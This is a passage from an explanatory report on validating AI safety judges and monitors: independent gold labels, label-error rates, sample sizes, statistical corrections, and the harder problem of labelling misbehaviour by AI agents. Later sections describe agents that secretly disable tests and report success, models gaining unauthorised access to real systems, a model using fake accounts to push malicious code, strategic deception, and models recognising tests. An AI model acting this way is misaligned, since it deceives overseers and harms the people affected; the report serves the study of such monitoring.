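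The datasets' labels aren't a perfect reference either. The researchers call them human labels, but only 1,709 of the 11,708 WildGuardMix items came from the test set that people annotated. The rest came from WildGuard's training set, where Rao and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label the generated responses. The kappa of 0.766 is therefore probably mostly a measure of agreement between two OpenAI models. WildGuard had also trained on many of these labels, which helps explain why it matched 98.7% of them before the change. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that people and AI together produced the safety labels in the other dataset, and *CourtGuard* (2026) says that GPT-4 assisted.

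Some of the disagreements may also reflect different policies. The deployer's policy counted a promise to help with a harmful request as a violation even if the response contained nothing harmful, and the datasets' annotators may not have applied that rule.

A judge's validated error rate limits how misleading its test can be. If the datasets' labels were correct, the judge would be wrong on 8.1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items and 7.0% of the WildGuardMix items, so a single classifier's score could be off by at most that much. The difference between two classifiers' scores could be off by up to 16 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 on WildGuardMix, because one score could be too high and the other too low. All six gains on the judge's labels are smaller than these limits, so the validation alone can't show that any of them is real.

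The actual bias is usually much smaller when neither classifier learned from the judge, because both will probably repeat a similar share of its errors and most of the bias will cancel. A developer can therefore reasonably use a validated judge to compare two off-the-shelf classifiers, provided that the test items resemble those in the validation and the judge's model and prompt haven't changed. The developer can also use the judge to check whether a student applies a policy much as the judge does. But the developer needs labels from another source to show that training on the judge's labels made a classifier more accurate.

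## What makes a gold set independent, and how large must it be?

A gold set is a set of items whose labels are treated as correct in an evaluation. To show whether a student improved on its labeller, the labels have to come from a source that doesn't share either one's errors. The set also has to be large enough to measure a difference that may be only a few percentage points.

### Requirements for independence

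Annotators need a written definition of what they are labelling, because people with different ideas of "harmful" will disagree however carefully they read. *BingoGuard* uses rubrics to sort harmful responses on 11 topics into four levels of severity. On invasion of privacy, for example, level 1 is general discussion and level 4 is actionable instructions. WildGuard flagged 6.5% of the level 1 responses in the project's test set and 86.0% of those at level 3. Its measured recall therefore depends heavily on whether level 1 responses count as harmful, and they may count as safe under some other policies.

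The label also has to describe whatever the classifier will score, which may be the prompt, the response or the whole conversation. In one item labelled "unsafe" in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the chatbot replies that there is no legal way to do it. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to look for labelling errors, and it changed this label to "safe". The correct label depends on whether the classifier is meant to judge the unsafe request or the safe reply. Annotators also need enough context. Avinash and colleagues cite controlled studies in which about 5% of posts got the wrong label when annotators ignored the context.

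Annotators should label every item in a gold set, without seeing the verdicts of the judge or the student. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset that people labelled only in part. Three models labelled every item, and the team accepted the label whenever all three agreed, which settled 20,133 items. People labelled the other 12,327. About 62% of the labels therefore come from models alone, and where all three made the same mistake, the wrong label remains.

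The items in the gold set should come from the traffic the classifier will handle, because error rates change with the style and subject of the text. The team can't also tune the classifier on these items. If tuning needs human labels too, it makes sense to split the labels in two and use one part only for the final test.

### Errors in human labels

Even a gold set that meets all these requirements will contain mistakes. The BingoGuard team had six annotators label 200 responses as safe or as one of four levels of harm, with at least three annotators per response. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave less weight to disagreements between neighbouring levels than between distant ones, was 0.67. Choosing among five levels is harder than choosing between safe and unsafe, but the team describes its agreement as comparable to what earlier safety benchmarks reported for two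 labels.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimated that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong across 11 safety datasets. The estimates were 2.2% to 5.7% for seven sets of labels on online comments, 4.46% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.96% for BeaverTails, and 12.36% and 15.11% for two datasets from Anthropic. People didn't check all of these apparent errors. The researchers looked for labels that conflicted with those of similar texts, assuming that texts with similar meanings have the same true label. This method could wrongly flag a correct label in a minimal pair, where a small change in wording changes the true label. It will also probably miss a mistake that annotators made on every text of a certain kind.

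Human annotators make systematic mistakes. *CourtGuard* lists harmless BeaverTails exchanges that annotators apparently marked unsafe because the topic was sensitive, much as a keyword rule would. It also reports HarmBench responses that annotators marked safe although they seemed to violate a policy, often when the request used a professional persona such as a journalist. But the CourtGuard team found these cases with its own safety classifier. The corrections may well be right, but a gold set corrected this way would favour that classifier.

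### Items with more than one reasonable label

Raters can disagree without either being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where raters consider two answers reasonable but have to pick one. People and language models may choose differently in these cases, which can make the worse judge look better.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments could reasonably be labelled either toxic or not toxic. On the 900 clear comments, judge A makes 18 mistakes and judge B makes 45. On the 100 ambiguous comments, people usually choose "not toxic" when they have to pick. B usually does the same and differs from them on 10, while A tends to choose "toxic" and differs on 80. Scored against the human labels, A has 98 errors and B has 55, even though A is more accurate on the clear comments.

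Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings.

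*DT-Guard* (2026) describes another approach for training data, relabelling an item "borderline" when the votes on it are split. But a split vote may only mean that one voter made a mistake, so it is a rougher guide than asking raters directly.

### Can imperfect labels show that a student beat its labeller?

If 7% of gold labels are wrong, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails, a perfect classifier will score 93%. A less accurate classifier that makes the same mistakes as the annotators could score higher.

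A classifier can score above the agreement rate between two annotators even if it is no more accurate than either of them. Suppose three annotators are each right on 90% of items and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, but their majority vote is right on 97.2%. A classifier that is also right on 90%, with independent errors, will match the majority vote on 87.8% of items, which is higher than the 82% agreement between two annotators.

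Only the gold labels on items where a student and its labeller disagree affect the comparison between them. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 items and the student is right on 30. If ten of those 50 gold labels are wrong at random, the student's lead shrinks from 30–20 to about 28–22. If all ten errors favour the labeller, the labeller appears to lead 30–20. Ten errors in 1,000 labels is a lower rate than Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimated for any of their datasets. The errors could all favour the labeller if, for example, the annotators and the labeller both overreact to the same words.

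*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examines ten common benchmarks for images, text and audio, and warns that label errors can mislead people about which model is best. For example, errors in the test labels could have produced WildGuard's small leads over GPT-4.

A developer can reduce this problem by having more careful annotators relabel the disagreements without knowing which model gave which verdict. They should relabel all the disagreements or a random sample, not only those where the first label contradicted the labeller.

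### How many items?

For a rate p measured on n random items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. To get an interval of ±w, the developer therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Measuring a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246, truly harmful items. At a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to label about 24,600 random items to find that many. Measuring recall to within 2.5 points would take four times as many.

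The cost of a gold set depends on who labels it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, paid 1.5 cents per judgement for its dataset of online comments, according to Zhu, Wang and colleagues. At that price, three judgements on each of 24,600 items would cost about $1,100. Trained annotators reading long conversations would cost much more.

Finding out which of two classifiers makes fewer errors can take fewer labels. In the example with 50 disagreements, the student was right on 60% of them, but the 95% interval runs from 46% to 74%, so the labeller could still be better. With about 93 disagreements and the same 60%, the interval would just exclude 50%.

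### Sampling by score and disagreement

A developer can label more of the items that are likely to be harmful, or on which the student and labeller disagree, instead of sampling all items at the same rate. This works if every item has a known chance of selection above zero and the developer weights each labelled item by the number of items it represents.

In this invented example, the developer divides 100,000 items into five groups using the two verdicts and the student's score:

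| Group | Items | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 600 | 200 | 3 | 150 | 450 |
| Only the student flags | 400 | 200 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Only the labeller flags | 500 | 250 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Neither flags, student's score just below its threshold | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Neither flags, low score | 94,500 | 1,050 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
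| Total | 100,000 | 1,900 | | 291 | 1,000 |

The student flags the first two groups, so it catches an estimated 610 of 1,000 harmful items. Ignoring the weights gives very different results:

| | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Student's recall | 61% | 79% |
| Labeller's recall | 55% | 69% |
| Student's precision | 61% | 57.5% |
| Student's false-positive rate | 0.4% | 10.6% |

As with verification bias, the unweighted sample contains too few of the harmful items that both models missed and too few ordinary harmless ones.

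A random sample of 1,900 items would contain only about 19 harmful ones, and its estimate of the student's recall would have an uncertainty of about ±22 points. The weighted sample reduces this to roughly ±13 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last group, where the one harmful item found represents 90. Estimated recall would be 67% if the annotators had found none there and 56% if they had found two. Labelling more items in that group would reduce the uncertainty most. The student's precision is much more certain, because it depends only on the 400 labelled items that the student flagged.

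### Correcting a judge's count

A developer with a few gold labels and many judge labels can use the gold labels to correct the judge's results. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for the judge's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it correctly passes. If θ is the true share of harmful items, the share the judge flags is

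flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers harmful items it catches and the second covers false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of items, then the true share of harmful items, θ, is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. In a set of 10,000 items, about 588 would be harmful. The judge would catch 529 of those and wrongly flag 471 harmless ones.

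When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the estimated harm rate. If the developer estimates specificity from 200 harmless gold items, a value of 0.95 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way. A specificity of 0.92 would give an estimated harm rate of 2.4%, and 0.98 would give 9.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test items. It also derives a formula for dividing the gold labels between harmful and harmless items, which in this example gives about six harmless items for every harmful one.

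The correction is harder to use for a student's recall, because the judge's error rate may differ between the harmful items the student catches and those it misses. Suppose the student catches 80% of harmful items and the judge never flags a harmless one. The judge flags 97.5% of the harmful items the student catches but only 60% of those it misses, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. Correcting both groups with that overall figure gives an estimated recall of 87% instead of the true 80%. A student trained on the judge's labels is likely to miss the same kinds of items as the judge, so the developer has to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for the two groups.

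### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average difference between the gold and judge labels on the gold set:

estimate = judge's average + average of (gold − judge)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of a large collection. In a random gold set of 1,000 items, it flags 96 and people mark 57 as harmful. The human rate in the gold set is therefore 3.9 percentage points below the judge's, and subtracting that difference from 10% gives an estimate of 6.1% for the whole collection. The gold labels alone would give 5.7%, but the judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the gold set than of the whole collection, which suggests that the gold set contained slightly less harm.

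A refinement called PPI++ scales this adjustment by how informative the judge is:

estimate = gold average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the gold set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. For the judge in this example, the best λ is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 5.9%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the gold set is a random sample. Their formulas give the following numbers for the same judge and a true rate of 5.9%, assuming unlimited judge labels:

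| Method | Gold labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,250 |
| PPI | 926 |
| PPI++ | 556 |

Here Rogan–Gladen does worse than counting the harmful items in the gold set, because it uses the gold labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many gold items were harmful. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven judges they tested made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did make the estimate more precise.

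### When the gold set doesn't match the items in use

PPI needs the average difference between gold and judge labels to be the same in the gold set as in use, which a random sample ensures. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, so the base rate can change. Lee and colleagues prefer it because developers often collect gold labels once and reuse them as the traffic changes.

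The table shows how each method performs when the true rate of harm is 5.9%. In the first case, half the gold items are harmful and the developer doesn't weight them. In the second, the gold set was a random sample, but the judge's specificity has since fallen from 0.95 to 0.90, perhaps because users' writing style changed.

| Method | Half the gold items are harmful | Judge's specificity has fallen |
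|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| PPI | 12.5% | 10.6% |

In the first case, the developer could correct PPI with weights if they knew how likely each item was to enter the gold set. The second case requires new gold labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related correction that allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of item, which helps when the mix of kinds changes.

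The same problem arises when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model and uses them to compare two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The correction increased the error because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

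A safety team could make this mistake by measuring a judge's errors on an unrelated classifier's verdicts, then using those errors to correct the score of a classifier trained on that judge's labels.

### How many gold labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. For each item, let the true score be 1 if the evaluated model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the judge's score be 1 if the judge considers the model right. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, then even with unlimited judge labels, n random gold labels can do the work of at most

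n / (1 − ρ²)

They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores and is right at least half the time. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half. This limit applies to any method that gives correct estimates on average and treats the items alike.

This applies to a student that is claimed to be more accurate than its labeller. If the claim is true, using the labeller as the judge can't reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

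The savings are smaller when the student and judge share errors. Suppose each is right on 90% of items. The table shows the most that 1,000 gold labels can be worth, according to Dorner and colleagues' formula:

| Share of the judge's errors that the student repeats | 1,000 gold labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1,640 |
| 50% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 1,080 |

At 80%, the student matches the judge on 96% of items, but the judge's labels are almost useless for measuring its accuracy.

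In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, using a judge could almost never halve the number of gold labels needed. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In theory, a judge that makes half as many errors as the model it judges could cut the number needed by up to three quarters. Dorner and colleagues also considered dividing the items into groups before sampling, as in the weighted example. Their experiments suggest that, for the strongest models, adding a judge to such a sample rarely cuts the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

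### Reporting the results

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes judge-based results say whether the results are raw or corrected, name any correction, and give the number of gold labels and the models whose outputs those labels covered. Authors should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals for the final results include. If they compare two models, they should also report how much the judge's quality, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, differs between them.

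If that measure is low, or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. In a second test, on mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, and the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

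## What changes when the target is misbehaviour by an AI system?

Labellers can usually see everything that makes a chatbot's response harmful by reading it, but an AI agent's transcript is often not enough to identify misbehaviour. Deception and sabotage depend on what the agent was trying to do and on events that the transcript may not show. Even a carefully made gold set may therefore share the AI judge's errors.

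### Why the truth is harder to get

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The access was clearly unauthorised, but the same commands could come from a model that still believed its instructions or from one that knowingly attacked a real organisation.

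Such cases are also extremely rare. Anthropic found three of the incidents through an AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, and found the fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had picked out for signs of internet access. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

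At that rate, a random sample of a million transcripts would almost certainly contain no incidents. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 9,200 false alarms on the 9.2 million. Finding all four known incidents again is mildly reassuring, but a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four may also be easier to find than average, since earlier searches had found them.

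Evidence that misleads an AI judge can also mislead people. Suppose an agent runs a script that secretly disables some failing tests, then reports that every test passed. If the transcript shows only the command and the report, a human annotator and an AI judge will probably both label the transcript innocent. A monitor that somehow detects the sabotage is then counted as wrong when it is scored against those labels.

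### Truth, or what a person would say

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People watching the footage would think the diamond was safe, even if the AI's internal predictions accounted for the theft.

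The developers therefore train a "reporter", which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on people's answers. It could learn to translate the information in that state into an answer, or to predict what a person watching the footage would say.

| Situation | True answer | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes |
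| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

In the first two situations, both kinds of reporter match every label, so more examples won't favour either. Adding examples of the third kind makes things worse, because people label them "yes" and training rewards the reporter that predicts people's answers. Careful annotators will be fooled less often, but they can't correctly label a case that fools all of them.

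Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to steer training towards the truthful reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and found a possible counterexample to each. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so the counterexamples don't show that training usually goes wrong. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, strong students corrected some of their labellers' errors.

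A misbehaviour monitor trained on annotators' verdicts might likewise learn to recognise sabotage, or it might learn to recognise transcripts that people find suspicious. As with keyword rules, a tester needs cases where these two possibilities predict different outputs, such as sabotage that looks innocent. But the tester can't get the true labels for these cases by asking people to read them.

### Substitutes for the truth

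Researchers use several substitutes for true labels:

| Source of the label | Example | What the label tells us | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A model is told to work secretly on a second task | What the model was told to do | Whether uninstructed misconduct looks similar |
| Outcomes | Hidden tests check a coding agent's program | Whether the program passes | Whether a failure was cheating or a mistake |
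| Planted behaviour | Developers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice | What the developers trained it to do | Whether it is trying to deceive Alice |
| A judge | A language model reads an agent's reasoning | How the reasoning looks to the judge | What the reasoning leaves out |
| Expert review | Specialists investigate a security incident | What happened, in detail | Often, why it happened |

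Most of these come up in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It is about strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

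Instructions often produce behaviour closer to acting. In MASK, a benchmark of honesty, one prompt makes the model a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the "President" asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that everything was secure, but also described its own upright posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction without intending to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than real prompts, though the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

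An instruction can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. But it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answers were false but honest. A dataset that labels statements deceptive because they contradict what the model said elsewhere would then mislabel these answers.

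Outcome checks don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. If a coding agent has written a program that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests, the program will probably fail hidden tests. But a program with an accidental bug can fail them too, and a sabotaged program that still works can pass.

An answer key has the same limitation. In an early version of one deception dataset, models received a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a prompt saying that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and that the reply must be a single letter. A wrong answer counted as deception if the model could normally answer the question correctly. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this, so the label "deceptive"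 was doubtful even though the answer was wrong.

Planted behaviour has a known origin, but it may be an automatic response rather than a strategy. To tell the difference, researchers can vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what its target believes. They can also try to plant a belief by training a model on documents that present a false claim as true. This sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, so they still have to check what the model believes. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it.

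Judges identify deception best when a model writes down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on written reasoning to be sound for 2025 models, but these labels count every unstated deception as honest. Suppose 70 of 100 deceptive transcripts state the intention. A detector that catches only those 70 has a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 70%. A better detector that also catches 20 of the other 30 appears to raise 20 false alarms.

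Experts can examine an incident more thoroughly, but they may disagree about its cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates nine of AISI's 43 test runs of Claude Mythos 5. In those nine, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

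These substitutes are more useful when the target doesn't involve intent. "The agent did something the user hadn't asked for" is easier to label than "the agent tried to deceive the user", and a monitor that reliably detects unrequested actions is still useful.

### Training a monitor on a neighbouring task

Martin and Roger trained monitors to detect misbehaviour by AI systems, and asked whether training on one criterion would help with another. The monitors were Qwen3 models that read a transcript and a written criterion, then answered 1 or 0.

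They trained a model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested it on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had also carried out a dangerous side task that nobody requested. Its improvement over the untrained model was 75% as large as the improvement from training directly on agent transcripts. For example, if the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and the directly trained one 0.92, the model trained on cyberattack requests would score 0.89. Adding cyberattack examples also helped when some agent transcripts were available for training, even when the examples outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1.

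Some of the improvement may have little to do with misconduct. A model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did surprisingly well on a separate test of covert reasoning. Martin and Roger think this was partly because the untrained model's scores on that test were badly calibrated.

They also tried training without true labels. In each round, the model reasoned about every item and gave a verdict, and was then trained to give the same verdicts without reasoning first. The improved model labelled the items again for the next round. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on true labels.

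This is better evidence of a student outperforming its labeller than most results for content classifiers. The original model produced the first labels using reasoning, and the final model outperformed it when also using reasoning. The test labels came from a different source, so the model wasn't scored against its own labels.

Random errors probably explain much of the gain. When the untrained model read the same transcript eight times, it might detect a side task on some readings and miss it on others. After classification training, it detected side tasks on nearly every reading. But if the model never detected a certain kind of side task, it would label those transcripts innocent in every round, and training would reinforce the mistake. True labels may also have helped indirectly, because Martin and Roger used results on a labelled test set to choose the learning rate, which they found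 mattered a lot.

Training also caused two kinds of failure. In "overflowing", a model trained on the question "Is this a cyber attack?" began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too. In "sticking", the model kept answering the old question when given a new one about the kind of text it was trained on. For example, when the new question was whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" for the harmful requests it had learned to flag, though it had answered correctly before training. In both cases, the model applied a rule learned from its training examples instead of answering the question in the prompt.

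Overflowing may be related to the useful transfer, since a model that learns a broader idea of harm than its prompt describes could also do better on agent misconduct. But if a developer narrows a monitor's policy, the monitor may still enforce the old, broader one. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both failures, with a small loss of accuracy on the original task. This training worked best after the classification training. When the team simply mixed the two, the long written answers outweighed the one-token verdicts.

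### What "true" means in those datasets

"True labels" has a different meaning in each of Martin and Roger's harm and misconduct datasets:

| Dataset | Where the label comes from | Which cases are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and chemical harm | The instruction to write a conversation to block or allow, with filtering based on Claude Opus 4.5's grades | Most grey areas, which the writing model was told to avoid |
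| Agent misconduct | Whether the agent carried out a hidden side task it had been given | Misconduct that nobody assigned |
| Covert reasoning | Whether the model had also been told to solve a mathematics problem | Reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't see even when it knew both tasks |

The cyber and chemical labels come partly from an AI judge, Opus 4.5. Conversations that Opus 4.5 misjudged could drop out of the data, so a monitor that makes the same errors may score too well.

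The agent and covert-reasoning labels are more independent, because the developers knew which task they had assigned without reading the transcript. These datasets can therefore include misconduct that would fool a reader, which is the kind of case needed to study the latent-knowledge problem. But the team removed the covert-reasoning cases that were hardest to see. This is reasonable, since no monitor can find reasoning that left no trace, but it means the score covers only the cases that remained. If 300 of 1,000 covert cases were removed because they were invisible, and a monitor caught 90% of the other 700, its test recall would be 90%, but it would have caught only 63% of all the cases.

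The self-labelled model nearly matched one that had learned from instructions, which a judge had filtered in places. These labels can't show whether either model would recognise misconduct that an agent had chosen for itself.

### Probes trained on synthetic examples

Probes need little enough computing power to run on every transcript, but they need labelled examples too. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Their target was harmful content rather than AI misconduct, but the problems with labels are similar. Claude models followed a written policy to write about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computing power.

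About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people trying to break through a different set of safeguards. A prompt counted as harmful if it led to a response that another classifier judged harmful. Attacks that this classifier missed were left out of this part of the test, so it can't show whether the probes would catch them. However, the classifier judged the responses while the probes read only the prompts, so their errors are less likely to coincide than if both had judged the same text.

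The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on held-out synthetic data. Besides the probes, Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layers of some models. These models did much worse on validation data than fully trained models with the same test performance, so a developer choosing by validation results would have wrongly rejected them.

Smith and colleagues point out that a deception probe can work on new cases only if the model's activations have something in common whenever it deceives. A probe trained on instructed lies may learn a pattern that occurs when a model plays a dishonest character, much as the content probes learned the sentence form of harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues don't claim that such a probe would fail on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it would work.

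### When people check a monitor's labels

Researchers often validate a monitor by having people label a sample of the same transcripts. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let four models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. Models that inspected it then decided whether to halt, proceed or fix part of the problem. They explained each decision in a few sentences, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, acting as the monitor, classified the reasoning. Two people who didn't write the paper independently classified 90 explanations from each stage without seeing the monitor's labels.

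| Stage | Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to inspect | Annotator A and annotator B | 92.2% | 0.65 |
| Whether to inspect | Annotator A and monitor | 94.4% | 0.63 |
| Whether to inspect | Annotator B and monitor | 92.2% | 0.64 |
| What to do next | Annotator A and annotator B | 82.2% | 0.77 |
| What to do next | Annotator A and monitor | 67.8% | 0.59 |
| What to do next | Annotator B and monitor | 81.1% | 0.75 |

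Agreement is higher at the first stage, but kappa between the annotators is lower. Nearly all the first-stage explanations weighed expected gains and losses, so annotator A and the monitor would have agreed on about 85% of them by chance.

Tafveez attributes the modest first-stage kappas to this imbalance rather than to confusion about the categories. That may be right, but the figures imply that only about seven of the 90 explanations fell outside the main category, and annotator A and the monitor disagreed on five of the 90. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the monitor recognises rarer kinds of reasoning, such as deliberately avoiding information, which are the ones a safety team would most want to find.

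At the second stage, the monitor agreed with annotator B about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, but clearly less well with annotator A. Someone who had used only annotator B would have thought the monitor was as good as a human annotator.

Agreement between the annotators and the monitor can't validate a misleading category either. The monitor labelled 98% to 99% of the explanations for proceeding as "rationalisation", including one in which the model correctly pointed out that a documentation error was harmless. Tafveez acknowledges that the definition covers any explanation that discusses how serious the problem is, whether or not the argument is sound. The annotators followed the same definition, so their agreement with the monitor doesn't show that the models were making excuses.

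The reason a model gives for a decision may also not be the real one. Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem in cases where models had declined to inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the change in at least 92% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Someone who read only the explanations would have overestimated how much the probability affected its decisions.

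Experiments like this can test a monitor's labels against behaviour only if the labels predict different results. Tafveez argues that the second-stage labels track behaviour, because every "rationalisation" case switched to halting once the problem became harder to fix. But every other case in that experiment also switched, so the result doesn't show that the labels distinguish anything.

### What an outsider can conclude

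Companies also use monitors as evidence that their own models are safe. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and evaluates that monitoring. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, METR published its assessment of the main argument about misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected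 a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review and didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

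A lack of detected incidents is hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall. Suppose a monitor finds no serious incidents in a year. If it catches 90% of incidents, there was probably at most one, because it would miss two only 1% of the time. If it catches 20%, there could easily have been five, because it would miss all five about a third of the time. Developers can estimate recall by planting cases, but that estimate may not hold for misconduct that arises on its own, particularly if the model can tell which cases are planted.

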